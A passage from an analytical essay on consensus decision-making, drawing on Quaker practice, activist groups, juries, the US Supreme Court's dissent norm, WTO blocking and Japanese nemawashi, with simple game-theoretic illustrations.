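She warns about groups that use consensus when their members' interests conflict. A secret ballot gives a shy newcomer as much weight as the most confident speaker, but in a consensus discussion he has to speak up and persuade the others to take him seriously. Suppose the better-off members of a food cooperative propose higher dues. A member who can't afford them may formally have a veto, but to use it he must either admit in public that he is short of money or think of a principle that higher dues would violate.

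Voting also leaves a minority with nothing if it loses every vote, and a veto its members felt able to use would protect them. Both of Mansbridge's groups had mostly common interests, so they are good evidence that inequality persists even in such groups, but weaker evidence about what consensus does where interests clash.

In a later essay, *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge argues that self-interest and even bargaining have a legitimate place in democratic discussion, because people can rarely settle a conflict fairly without acknowledging it. Quakers ask members to put their own preferences aside, which is a good defence against greedy objectors but makes things harder for objectors who are poor.

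### The Quaker method without the Quakers

The Quaker record suggests that agreeing on how to decide matters more than sharing beliefs. Sheeran found that Friends who disagreed about whether Jesus was God still conducted business together, whereas Philadelphia Yearly Meeting had split over how people come to know God's will. But these are two cases from one religion, so groups that adopted the procedure without the religion are a better test.

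Movement for a New Society (MNS), a network of radical pacifists, grew out of a Quaker antiwar group in Philadelphia in 1971. Cornell (2020) explains in *Movement for a New Society and Contemporary Anarchism* that its founders combined Quaker practice with techniques from professional mediation. They hoped that a formal consensus procedure would help quieter members and restrain the egos of veteran activists. The procedure suited the early years, when the group was still looking for ideas.

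MNS never had more than about 300 members, and it closed in 1988. Its main founder, George Lakey, partly blames strict consensus. The interview *Activism and the limits of consensus* (Rai and Lakey, 2012) describes a plan to change the organisation's structure. After long debate, the Philadelphia members had almost agreed to it when someone who had joined about three weeks earlier came to a meeting, disliked the plan and blocked it. Cornell reports that another member, Betsy Raasch-Gilman, also blamed a growing preoccupation with lifestyle, the way members dealt with oppression in their own ranks, and the weaknesses of a decentralised structure.

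The Quaker meetings at Gwynedd or Montreal could have considered how much weight the newcomer's objection deserved. MNS had dropped that power along with the theology, so someone who had been a member for three weeks had a stronger veto than lifelong Friends have in those meetings. MNS members shared a view of how to decide, but it gave them no way to tell a serious objection from a trivial one.

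The method reached a much larger public through the Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Kauffman, in *The Theology of Consensus*, says two staff members of a Quaker peace organisation suggested consensus in 1976 and kept religion out of their training. The following spring about 1,400 people occupied the site. They worked in small "affinity groups", each of which sent someone to a coordinating council. Kauffman says the council spent nearly all its time on minor issues until the authorities ordered the protesters to leave. Cornell calls the occupation a stunning feat of organisation. Cornell also thinks the method worked well over the next two weeks, when the protesters were under arrest in armories and bargained jointly over their release, so the two accounts may both be right about different days.

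Consensus then became the usual method for direct-action groups in the United States. According to Kauffman, the general assembly at Occupy Wall Street in 2011 could not deal with the camp's daily needs. *Consensus or Truth?*, a participant's account from 2011, describes a simpler procedure at Occupy DC than the elaborate one used in New York. It had a single facilitator and was closer to the Quaker original. Kauffman concludes that consensus often works in small groups but fails in large ones and where interests compete.

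*Consensus Revisited* (2015), a reply by a consultant to cooperative groups, blames the way these protesters used the method. Nobody had checked whether the participants had compatible values, and few of them had learned the procedure. The consultant would allow a block only if a proposal violated one of the group's core values, contradicted its existing policy or threatened it with serious harm. The consultant thereby concedes a good deal to Kauffman, because a protest open to anyone has no practical way to screen people for compatible values.

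Small groups with a common way of life can also have trouble with consensus. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *Busting the Myth that Consensus-with-Unanimity Is Good for Communities* describes Green Meadow, a community that required unanimity and where members often blocked proposals. People who used to make proposals gave up, and some moved away. Attendance at business meetings fell from 25 or 30 to eight or nine.

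Sociocracy, a Dutch system of management, deals with the problem by restricting what counts as an objection. Kees Boeke, a Quaker educator, ran his school on principles taken from Friends' meetings. A former pupil, Gerard Endenburg, adapted them for his electrical engineering company in the 1970s. A small group, called a circle, adopts a proposal if nobody has a reasoned objection, usually an argument that the proposal would prevent the circle from doing its job. Employees don't need a common faith because they can judge objections against the purpose the company gives each circle.

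Romme built his simulation with "circular" organisations like these in mind, and sociocracy arranges its circles in the kind of hierarchy he recommended. But the simulation cannot show how often real circles deadlock, or how often colleagues dismiss an awkward objection as unreasoned.

### Who joins and who leaves

MNS worked hard to give its members a common outlook. In January 1976 it had 19 communal households within ten blocks of West Philadelphia, each with four to 11 people. Members studied politics together, sang together, and sometimes paused a difficult meeting to counsel each other in pairs. Training courses lasted from a day to a year. But the network defined membership loosely, so a person could block its decisions before most of this had affected them.

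Departures can produce agreement even if training fails. Suppose 30 members of a group of 100 disagree with its direction. Each year 20% of these dissenters and 5% of the other members leave, and nobody joins. After five years, dissenters make up only about 15% of the group, although no one has changed their mind. A visitor at that point would find the group more harmonious than before and might credit its method of discussion.

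Blunden thinks something similar applied to the affinity groups of the Spanish anarchists, circles of a dozen or so friends. He knows of no evidence that they decided by consensus, though he can hardly imagine them voting. If a serious disagreement arose, he argues, the friends would form new groups. The disagreement was then between groups, and their federation had no way to settle it.

People who don't block sometimes leave too. At Green Meadow, members who wanted to get something done withdrew, which would have left a smaller group that was no less prone to blocking. In the 1980s, students of colour in the anti-apartheid movement at Berkeley objected to meetings that lasted four to eight hours and proposed using representatives. The mostly white Campaign Against Apartheid refused. Kauffman quotes two of the students, who later wrote that hardly any students of colour took part in planning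 after that. At Berkeley, the procedure selected people with free time, whatever their values.

### What a member gains by blocking

Suppose a member who dislikes a proposal would gain *g* by blocking it and lose *c* in time, effort and goodwill. If he thinks only of himself, he blocks when *g* is greater than *c*. The proposal's value to everyone else, *V*, affects his choice only if he can demand a share *s* of it in return for his consent. He then also has a reason to hold out when *sV* is greater than *c*.

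Buchanan and Tullock's last landowner has an *s* close to one, so the more valuable the development, the more he gains by refusing to sign. A Quaker's *s* is close to zero, because asking for a favour would discredit his objection. An important decision therefore need not be hard to make by consensus, but it becomes hard if a member has a lot to lose from it personally or can sell his consent.

Juries regularly reach unanimous verdicts, which suggests that the importance of a decision isn't what makes unanimity fail. A felony verdict may decide how the defendant spends the next 20 years, but the jurors go home afterwards whatever the result. They have little to gain by holding out, since selling a vote would be a crime and delay would keep them in a room with annoyed strangers for more days.

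Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002), in *Are Hung Juries a Problem?*, collected figures on how often juries in the United States fail to agree.

| Trials | Share with a hung jury |
|---|---|
| Felony trials in 30 state courts | 6.2% on average |
| Federal criminal trials, 1980–97 | 2.5% |
| About 100 felony trials in each of four courts, counting a jury as hung if it deadlocked on any charge: | |
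| District of Columbia | 22.3% |
| Los Angeles County | 19.5% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 7.7% |
| Bronx County, New York | 3.1% |

The broad definition used for the last four courts raises their rates. Across state courts, hung jury rates ranged from 0.1% in one county in Washington state to 14.8% in Los Angeles. Of the 32,753 felony jury trials in the National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries*, 71% ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal and 6% in a hung jury, with other mistrials making up the rest. That hung jury rate is close to the 5.5% that Kalven and Zeisel reported in 1966.

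In the other trials, a surprisingly large proportion of jurors said anonymously that they would have reached a different verdict on their own. They had disagreed but given way, so part of the juries' success comes from a low *b*.

If jurors held out independently of one another, a hung-jury rate of 6% would mean that each of the 12 had about a 0.5% chance of holding out. Almost every hung jury would then have only one or two holdouts. In the four courts, only 42% of hung juries had so few. Most hung juries therefore seem to result from cases that divide the jury more broadly, rather than from one stubborn juror. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that weak evidence was the most common reason for deadlock.

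The jurors' backgrounds mattered less than one might expect. *How Much Justice Hangs in the Balance?* (Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman, 1999) noted that the District of Columbia, a single, diverse city, stood out among federal circuits for its high rate of deadlock. This might suggest that people who are alike agree more easily, but the later study found no link between state courts' rates and the make-up of their populations, and jurors' race did not predict deadlock.

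Buchanan and Tullock's argument is about people deciding matters that affect their own interests, so juries are not a counterexample to it. Conscientious jurors care about the verdict, and lawyers can remove some unsuitable people before the trial. But juries show that 12 strangers can usually reach a unanimous decision on a very important matter when none of them gains by preventing it.

Unimportant decisions can go badly for a similar reason. Nobody at Seabrook stood to gain much from the minor issues that occupied the council, but talking about them took little effort. The newcomer who blocked the reform of MNS had spent only three weeks in the organisation, and so had little to lose if it failed to adapt.

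### Size and outside pressure

In *Decisions by Consensus in Councils and Committees* (1965), the anthropologist F. G. Bailey drew partly on his knowledge of Indian villages to examine which councils reach consensus. He contrasted elite councils with arena councils. Members of an elite council see themselves as a ruling group with a common interest against the public, so they prefer to hide their divisions. In an arena council, each member represents one of several rival sections of the public. A member who compromises may look like a traitor to his supporters, so he has a personal reason to block even a harmless proposal.

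Bailey also expected consensus in councils that deal mainly with outsiders, or that have to get things done but can't punish people who refuse to cooperate. A council that can't force anyone to repair the village well needs the agreement of the people who will do the work. He thought consensus was practical only in small councils.

An outside opponent can have a similar effect on a whole community. Mansbridge, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Adversary Democracy*, says an external threat can briefly convince citizens that only their common interests count. That may be why consensus worked among the Seabrook protesters while they were under arrest, when they all wanted to get out on good terms and were dealing with the same authorities. The Occupy camp had opponents too, but its assembly also had to run the camp, and no common enemy united its members on how to do that.

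### Measuring values before the decision

Shared values can explain any result after the event if a group's survival is taken as proof that its members had enough in common, and its breakup as proof that they didn't. *Consensus Revisited* comes close to this reasoning when it blames the failures at Seabrook and Occupy on people whose values nobody had measured. The explanation can also be circular, depending on how consensus is defined. In Shils and Lipsitz's *Consensus*, the sociologist Edward Shils defines consensus in a society as approximate agreement about what decisions it should make, together with some feeling of unity. Shared values cannot explain consensus in that sense, because they are part of the definition.

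Consensus methods may also produce shared values. Beerbohm (2022), in *Jane Mansbridge, Beyond Adversary Democracy*, reads Mansbridge's book as proof that a group's rules can create new ways for members to relate as equals, as well as regulate their conflicts. Quakers who have attended meetings for 30 years may share an outlook because of the method.

An independent measure has to come from something other than the group's record of agreement. The expert ratings that Bochsler and colleagues used for Switzerland meet this condition, and they suggest that parties can share power without sharing goals. The jury study is less useful. Members of hung juries rated the law in their case as less fair than other jurors did, but they answered after the deadlock, so frustration might have affected their ratings.

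Researchers could test this better by questioning members privately when they join, before anyone knows which proposals are coming. They would ask separately about members' goals, their factual beliefs, and the kinds of objection they think should be able to stop a decision, then see which answers predicted later blocking. They would also need to repeat the questions every year and track who left. If the members who stayed still gave their original answers but the group had become more alike, departures would be the reason. If their answers had become more similar, training or discussion would be a likelier reason.

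## Norms against blocking and the threat of a vote

Even people who share an outlook lose from some of their group's decisions, and most let those decisions pass. Governments often do the same. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don’t Veto Players Use Their Power?*, ask why EU member states with a veto usually support a change even when their own positions are closer to the existing policy. Krick thinks this kind of question often rests on a mistake, because many members who seem to have a veto lack an effective one.

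### Krick's argument

Krick uses the word "veto" narrowly. Objections in any useful discussion rule out some options and delay others, but she counts an objection as a veto only if it stops a proposal at the end, when people have run out of arguments and have begun to accept the proposal. The block may be only temporary, since blocked proposals tend to come back.

Her first premise is that such a late objection breaks the group's norms. By then everyone has had a chance to speak, and the others expect anyone with a vital interest at stake to have mentioned it. Each person who accepts the proposal makes it harder for the next one to object. In a close-knit group, a member who blocks may damage friendships and look selfish. In an expert committee, he needs an argument that his colleagues recognise as valid. Governments have weaker personal ties, but they worry about criticism at home.

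Her second premise is that members differ in how much of this pressure they can bear. She expects late objections mainly from powerful members and from people who don't depend on the others' approval. For the World Trade Organization (WTO), she relies on *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* by Ehlermann and Ehring (2005), who thought a government objecting alone would face so much pressure that perhaps only a big member could hold out for long.

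The third premise concerns groups that can fall back on a majority vote when consensus fails. In such a group, a member who refuses to give way doesn't stop the decision, because the others can take it without him. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened both to veto the European Council's choice of Jean-Claude Juncker as president of the European Commission and to call for a vote on it. Krick points out that the two threats contradict each other, since the vote required only a qualified majority. Cameron and Hungary's Viktor Orbán voted against Juncker, and the nomination went through. Krick accepts that forcing a vote can still make political sense, because it shows voters where a minister stood and weakens the group's commitment to the decision.

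She acknowledges that some consensus groups do give each member a veto, depending on their culture and on who holds power in them. A fallback vote also has no effect if everyone knows the group will never use it, and she gives the WTO as an example. Her argument applies less strongly to a formal unanimity rule, where the others may resent a member's refusal but would not question the right to refuse.

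### Is the veto a myth?

Krick's definition makes vetoes rare before she looks at any evidence. In the committees Urfalino describes, she might treat most objections as ordinary debate, even though an objection halfway through a meeting can stop a proposal as effectively as one at the end. A chair who expects an objection may also never put the proposal to the meeting. Late vetoes would therefore be rare whether members had no real veto or everyone took the veto so seriously that nobody risked provoking one.

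The first two premises show that blocking has bad consequences for the member who does it, and worse ones for some members than for others. A junior member may therefore never dare to use his veto, which is a good reason to doubt that it is "effective", but his senior colleague still has a veto that works.

Only the third premise removes the veto altogether, and it requires a majority that supports the proposal and is allowed and willing to vote. The EU Council usually has such a majority. Quaker meetings and the ringi procedure have no fallback vote, so the premise does not apply to them. The norms Krick describes can also protect an objector, because she says members may punish someone who presses for a vote while people are still making arguments and their positions are converging.

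"Myth" is a fair description of the individual veto in the Council, but it is too strong as a general claim. Krick relies on other researchers' case studies and does not count how often late objections succeeded. Her evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the word "consensus" is not enough to infer a veto without checking what happens to a member who objects.

### The price of one block

A simple repeated game shows when the fear of losing goodwill is enough to prevent a block. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a member gains *g* by blocking a proposal today. The others then cooperate less with him, which costs him *c* in every later round. He counts a loss in the next round as only δ times as bad as the same loss today, with δ between 0 and 1, because he is impatient or may have left by then. His later losses add up to

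δ*c* + δ²*c* + δ³*c* + … = δ*c*/(1 − δ),

so he refrains from blocking if *g* ≤ δ*c*/(1 − δ).

With *c* = 1, the limit is 9 if δ is 0.9 and only 1 if δ is 0.5. A member who would lose 5 from a proposal therefore lets it pass in the first group but blocks it in the second.

This works only if membership lasts, since a member at his final meeting loses nothing by blocking. The others would also have to hold a block against a member for at least eight rounds to deter him. If they forgive him after three, the limit in the first group falls from 9 to about 2.4, and he blocks the proposal.

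They must also be willing to punish him, which may mean losing a useful colleague's help. If they need him more than he needs them, they may punish him half-heartedly. Halving *c* lowers the limit in the first group to 4.5, which is already too low to stop him. This is one way to explain Krick's point that powerful members can block more easily.

The formula does not include the merit of an objection, so a penalty that deters a member from holding out for a favour also deters a member whom the proposal would seriously harm, as long as both have the same amount at stake.

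A fallback vote deters blocking by reducing what a member can expect to gain from it. If he thinks the others will outvote him with probability *v*, blocking is worth only (1 − *v*)*g* to him. In the group where δ is 0.5, he lets the proposal that leaves him 5 worse off pass once *v* reaches 0.8. Even a group whose members don't expect to stay long can therefore prevent most blocks, if they believe a vote will follow.

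### When justices stopped hiding their dissents

The US Supreme Court has always decided cases by majority, so one justice alone has never been able to block a decision. But for much of the Court's history, the losing justices usually kept their disagreement to themselves and the Court published a unanimous opinion. Its record shows that a norm against public dissent can be strong and still disappear quickly.

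Scholars had long assumed that the norm existed, but a high rate of unanimity could also mean that the justices agreed. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001), in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, tested the assumption with the docket books of Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888, which record the justices' votes in private conference. They found that justices who had disagreed in conference then presented a united front in public. Comparable evidence is missing for Quaker meetings and the Swiss cabinet. The evidence is imperfect, since a justice may have changed his mind after reading the draft opinion.

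Cushman's *Inside the Taft Court* also uses docket books, from William Howard Taft's time as chief justice (1921 to 1930), to distinguish decisions that began unanimous from those that became unanimous because justices gave way after the conference. Taft, Oliver Wendell Holmes and James Clark McReynolds look friendlier to civil rights and civil liberties in the published opinions than in their private votes. According to *William Howard Taft and the Importance of Unanimity*, 84% of the Taft Court's opinions were unanimous. Taft thought it more important to give the Court's judgment weight than to record his own disagreement.

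The norm against open dissent then collapsed. Above the Law, a legal news site, calculated the share of cases with at least one dissent in every term since 1850. That share first reached 38% in 1942, peaked at 81% in 1952 and averaged 61% from 1942 to the 2022 term. Open dissent is still normal. In the 2024 term, according to Epstein, Martin and Nelson, the average justice was in the majority in 83% of argued cases and 70% of divided ones, which implies that the Court divided in somewhat more than half of argued cases.

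*On the Mysterious Demise of Consensual Norms in the United States Supreme Court* (Walker, Epstein and Dixon, 1988) examines several possible causes of the change, which it describes as radical and apparently permanent. One common explanation is that Harlan Fiske Stone, who became chief justice in 1941, tolerated dissent more than Taft had. The justices were also unusually new to the Court. By the autumn of 1941, seven of the nine had served for less than five years.

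Justices serve for life and see each other constantly, so their δ in the repeated game should be high. The collapse of the Court's norm against dissent suggests that lasting membership is not enough if nobody punishes a breach. A chief justice who doesn't mind dissent lowers *c*. Each colleague who dissents also lowers it, because the next dissent then attracts less attention. The norm may have depended on a few people enforcing it, which would explain why it collapsed suddenly after lasting for generations.

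This did not stop the Court from deciding cases, because five votes were still enough. Had it needed unanimity and the justices behaved the same way, it would have left about three in five cases since 1942 undecided. The justices would surely have compromised more under such a rule, but a body that depends on a norm against blocking cannot fall back on a majority vote if the norm fails.

### A vote that nobody calls

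The WTO has 166 members and adopts a decision unless a member formally objects at the meeting. Under Article IX of its founding agreement, members who can't reach consensus vote, with one vote each and usually a simple majority. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) also describes an unwritten norm. Members expected one another to block only when a vital national interest was at stake, as they had under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO.

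Restraint failed most visibly over the WTO's Appellate Body, whose seven members used to hear appeals in trade disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* recounts that the United States blocked the reappointment of some members during the Obama administration but later let the WTO fill the seats by consensus. Since 2017 it has refused to let any new selection begin. By December 2019 the body had fewer than the three members it needs to hear an appeal, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no members, and the ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending. Pan (2025), in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*, counted 31 such cases at the end of 2024.

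The United States is still blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, the group's 102nd attempt. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again. The United States accuses the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. If that complaint concerns a vital interest, the United States could argue that it is following the old norm, which sets no limit on how long a member may block.

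Opponents of the block on appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body have far more than a majority, but it is unclear whether the rules allow them to vote. The Dispute Settlement Body, which makes the appointments, must decide by consensus. To vote, members would have to move the matter to the General Council, where the same governments are represented but voting is allowed. Vidigal (2020), in *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority would Undermine, Not Preserve the Rule of Law*, argues that this would break the WTO's rules. Pan thinks it would be lawful, because courts interpret an organisation's founding treaty partly in light of what the organisation needs to function. Steptoe's *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision making* also finds a legal basis for a vote.

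The legal doubt is only part of the reason members haven't voted. Pan reports that they fear setting a precedent, and that some of them want to reform the Appellate Body too and would lose leverage once it was working again. They also worry that the United States would leave the WTO. A government risks little by backing Colombia's proposal, so the 132 sponsors would not necessarily support a vote. The WTO has hardly voted since 1995, when members approved Ecuador's entry and some exemptions by postal ballot.

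In the repeated game, the United States has a lot to gain by blocking and little to fear from the other members, who want access to its market. Pauwelyn (2026) argues in *A framework for WTO reform* that members guard their veto over new rules because the WTO enforced those rules through an automatic disputes process that was hard to escape. Many small countries guard the veto too, because a majority that could appoint judges over American objections might later impose rules on them.

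Vidigal's *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority* (2021) suggests that even an unlikely vote could change how a holdout negotiates. But in the repeated game, a 10% chance of a vote lowers the gain from blocking by only 10%, so it would sway only a government that was already close to giving way. Ehlermann and Ehring recommended in 2005 that members make the possibility of a vote more visible and blocking more damaging to the member that does it. That would help, but members would have to threaten a vote that most of them don't want to hold.

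Other members besides the United States also block. In 2024 India alone stopped the WTO from adopting an investment agreement that 126 members had negotiated and that would have placed no obligations on India. South Africa and Türkiye later joined it. These three are hardly the biggest powers in world trade, so Krick's second premise holds only loosely here. Members also could not fall back on a vote, because the WTO's founding agreement lets them add such an agreement "exclusively by consensus". The outcome was the same as for the Appellate Body, where a vote may be possible but no member calls one.

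WTO members have found ways round both kinds of block. Some have set up an interim arrangement for appeals among themselves, which 54 had joined by the end of 2024, half of them EU countries. A group of 66 has gone ahead with an agreement on electronic commerce outside the WTO's legal framework. Like the Quakers who left to form new yearly meetings, these members can act together once they no longer need the objector's consent. But the interim arrangement can't settle disputes with the United States, which hasn't joined it.

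Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, lists several governments' proposals to change how consensus works. Argentina would require any member objecting to a new agreement among some of the members to give written reasons and prove that a vital national interest is at stake. Australia argues that voting is already a lawful fallback and that only habit prevents it. India and the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries defend the existing rule, and their position is strong because an amendment to it takes effect only if every member accepts it. According to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, a two-day meeting in October 2026 produced no decision on reform.

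### How much of the rule remains

A norm against blocking is compatible with a consensus rule as long as any objection raised still stops the proposal. Suppose that dissenters' potential losses are spread evenly between 0 and 10. With a limit of 9, only one dissenter in ten blocks, and the first toy model's group of seven passes about 81% of its proposals. With a limit of 1, nine in ten block and the group passes about 11%. The higher limit removes most vetoes but keeps those of the members with the most at stake. This is still rule by consensus, and probably a better version than one in which any dislike blocks a proposal.

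This assumes that everyone faces the same penalty for blocking. A powerful member of the first group, whom the others can penalize by only 0.2 a round, has a limit of 1.8 and would block 82% of the proposals he dislikes, while his colleagues block 10%. All have the same formal right to block, but in practice the group needs his consent far more often than anyone else's. Quaker meetings try to avoid this by asking how much weight the objection deserves, although they too listen more readily to members they respect. At the WTO, the penalty depends largely on the size of a country's market.

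A group no longer has a consensus rule if its members outvote anyone who objects, as in the EU Council, even if they rarely have to. It is harder to tell whether a group still has the rule when nobody has objected for twenty years. Its members may have a veto they have never needed, or they may have lost it without noticing, and they can't find out which until one of them tries to use it.

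## Negotiation before the decision, and what it hides

When nobody objects at a meeting, the organiser may have already dealt with the objections. Japanese employees do this through nemawashi, and Swiss officials consult interest groups before a bill reaches parliament. The formal decision is then quick, but the earlier talks also take time and leave fewer records.

### What private talks do

Suppose a head teacher wants lessons to start an hour earlier and needs all her staff to agree. She talks to them one at a time. She may learn that the sports teacher would object because a club uses the hall until nine, and rewrite the plan so that sports lessons keep their old time. She may win over the music teacher, who hates early mornings, by backing his request for a piano. Or she may raise the matter with a tired colleague every day for two weeks until he gives in.

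In the toy model, rewriting the plan lowers *d*, because the sports teacher no longer disagrees. The piano and the pestering lower only *b*, because two people still dislike early mornings but won't block the plan. Learning who would object changes neither *d* nor *b*, but it lets the head drop a plan that would have failed. A group that drops such plans early will have a record of almost perfect agreement, however often its members disagree.

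The private talks may not save much time. If the head spends half an hour with each of six colleagues, the talks use six hours of working time, compared with seven for a one-hour meeting of all seven people. Adding ten minutes for everyone to confirm the result brings the total for the private talks to just over seven hours. Talking separately saves time when people have separate objections, because nobody has to sit through anyone else's, but wastes it when a change that suits one person upsets another and the head has to go round again.

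Trading support across issues can produce agreements that would fail if each issue were decided separately. Suppose three neighbours decide everything unanimously. A new roof would leave Ana better off by 5 and Carla by 1, but Ben worse off by 2. A lift would leave Ben better off by 5 and Carla by 1, but Ana worse off by 2. Ben would veto the roof alone and Ana would veto the lift alone, but all three gain if both are built: Ana and Ben by 3 each, and Carla by 2.

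Now suppose each project would cost Carla 4. Under majority rule, Ana and Ben could trade votes and pass both projects, although the three neighbours together would lose 2. Under unanimity, Carla would block them. Her veto makes vote trading safer for members, but it doesn't protect non-members, such as a tenant whose rent goes up.

The trade also needs trust if the decisions come months apart, since Ana may lose interest in the lift once she has her roof. And the minutes will record two unanimous decisions, although each project had an opponent.

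### Bargaining in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity makes people bargain harder. They had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, without talking. Each student proposed a division, the group voted on all three proposals, and a computer randomly chose which one counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students decided by majority and half by unanimity, over 15 games with changing partners.

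A player who cares only about money should accept about 30%. If the proposal fails, £18 remains, and a player with the same prospects as everyone else can expect a third of that, or £6, which is 30% of the original £20.

In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap exists because unanimity required more people to say yes, but individuals also rejected 64% of offers at the predicted level under unanimity, compared with 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg think this is because a player who says no under majority rule risks getting nothing next time. In the last ten games, 78% of majority proposals left one player with nothing, whereas under unanimity almost every proposal gave each player at least 30%.

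Holding out gained players little. In the 22 cases where a player voted against a proposal under unanimity and the computer then chose that proposal, the average rejected offer was 28% and the next one was 32%. The delay cost the group £2, and if those percentages are shares of the money available at the time, the offer to the player rose by only 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76.

Miller and Vanberg's later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), found more delay in larger groups under both rules. Contrary to Buchanan and Tullock's expectation, unanimity did not add more delay in large groups than in small ones.

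These results support Buchanan and Tullock's account of why people hold out, but they are little help in estimating how often members of a lasting institution do so, because the students were strangers who couldn't discuss a proposal, return a favour or punish a stubborn partner later.

In Agranov and Tergiman's *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (2018), 155 students in Los Angeles played a bargaining game in groups of five. Each group had 250 tokens to divide by unanimous agreement, and the tokens shrank by 20% each time the group failed to agree. In half the sessions, players could send typed messages, to the whole group or privately, before the proposer made an offer. The table shows the last five of 15 games, by which time players understood the game.

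| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the first proposal failed | 44% | 7% |
| Share of the original tokens that groups kept | 85% | 99% |
| Final divisions that were exactly equal | 29% | 95% |

Over 90% of the players who discussed the game wrote only to the whole group, and they mostly argued for fairness. Nemawashi is private, so the experiment is not direct evidence for it. Agranov and Tergiman had earlier found that under majority rule, players mostly wrote in private, and that proposers used the messages to make the others compete for a place in the winning coalition.

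The players also had an obvious fair answer, an equal split, and could talk without penalty. Merkel and Vanberg (2019), in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, ran an experiment in which every second of talk made it more likely that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. If it did, each player received a fixed payment. Groups under unanimity talked longer and broke down more often than groups under majority rule when these payments were unequal, but unanimity caused no extra delay when they were equal.

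So talking makes agreement easier to reach, but it can take up some of the time it saves in voting. This is more likely when no outcome is obviously fair, as with the school timetable.

Negotiation is also harder when members don't know how much a proposal would hurt the others. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) use a theoretical model to show that a proposer must offer members more to win their votes under unanimity, because each member benefits from seeming hard to please. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that a member therefore has a reason to vote no on the first proposal simply to improve the second. The same reasoning would apply to a manager whom junior staff visit during nemawashi, except that his first refusal would not appear in any record.

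A group that has talked for decades might need to talk less. In 12 of the 75 late games in which Agranov and Tergiman allowed messages, the proposer made an offer before anyone had written anything. Most of these offers were also equal splits, and more than nine in ten passed. The players had apparently learned what the others would accept, though they did so in less than an hour and for only one kind of decision.

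### Pooling what people know

A jury has to combine information as well as settle conflicts. Suppose three jurors start out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and each receives a clue that is right 70% of the time. One juror's clue points to innocence. If conviction requires unanimity, his vote matters only when the other two vote guilty. If they voted according to their clues, two clues point to guilt and one to innocence, which makes guilt 70% likely. So he should vote guilty, against his own clue. But if everyone reasons like this, the votes no longer show which clues the jurors received.

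If the jurors talk first, they can count the clues. Those who want the same verdict for the same evidence will then agree, whatever the voting rule.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different results, much as theory predicts. Discussion made the differences much smaller and improved decisions under all three rules.

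If this holds outside the laboratory, a consensus body that discusses matters thoroughly may reach much the same decisions as it would by majority vote. Its record would then depend more on the quality of its discussions than on its formal rule. But the participants risked little by revealing a clue, whereas an employee who reveals information that embarrasses his director risks much more, especially if they will work together for another twenty years.

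### When people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure. For example, an employee falsifies his preference if he thinks a merger is foolish but praises it in front of the director. Standing aside in a Quaker meeting is not preference falsification, because the member has told the meeting that he disagrees.

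Suppose all ten members of a committee privately oppose a plan. Two will speak up once they have heard one objection. The third needs to hear two, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody goes first, so the plan passes without opposition. If one of the first two becomes slightly braver and objects unprompted, the other joins him, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have objected, though none has changed his opinion of the plan. Kuran used thresholds of this kind to explain why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

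Silence can also mislead a group about facts. Suppose a chair thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan has a serious flaw, and that each of six colleagues would notice such a flaw half the time. If everyone who notices it speaks up, silence from all six reduces the chance of a flaw to about 1.5%. If only one in ten of those who notice it speaks up, the chance is still about 42%. A chair who wrongly assumes that colleagues are frank will be far too confident in the plan.

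Private talks could help, since some people are franker without an audience. But only the organiser hears all the answers. He can visit the likely supporters first and then truthfully tell everyone else that most people have agreed. Nobody but him can tell how reluctant those supporters were.

Ko, Kohda and Uchihira (2022), in *Applying Nudges to Nemawashi*, worry that the person conducting nemawashi can create a biased consensus in advance and so reduce the diversity of ideas. This is plausible, but they assume the loss rather than measure it. Their evidence is questionnaires at one Japanese company, where more than 80% of 30 employees in planning work thought nemawashi effective.

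A second questionnaire asked employees whether each of ten "nudges", or ways of steering people without removing their freedom to choose, would improve or worsen the recognised strengths and weaknesses of nemawashi. The paper gives the sample size as 20 in one place and 30 in another. Two of the lowest scores went to narrowing down the options and to preparing the choices one wants the decision-maker to make. Both sound rather like ordinary nemawashi, so the answers slightly support the worry.

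Ko and colleagues then propose a model built from the better-rated nudges, such as giving people information when they want it and time to review what has happened. They had not tested the model. A direct test would count the options people were seriously considering before the talks and those left afterwards.

### Agreement on paper: Japan in 1941

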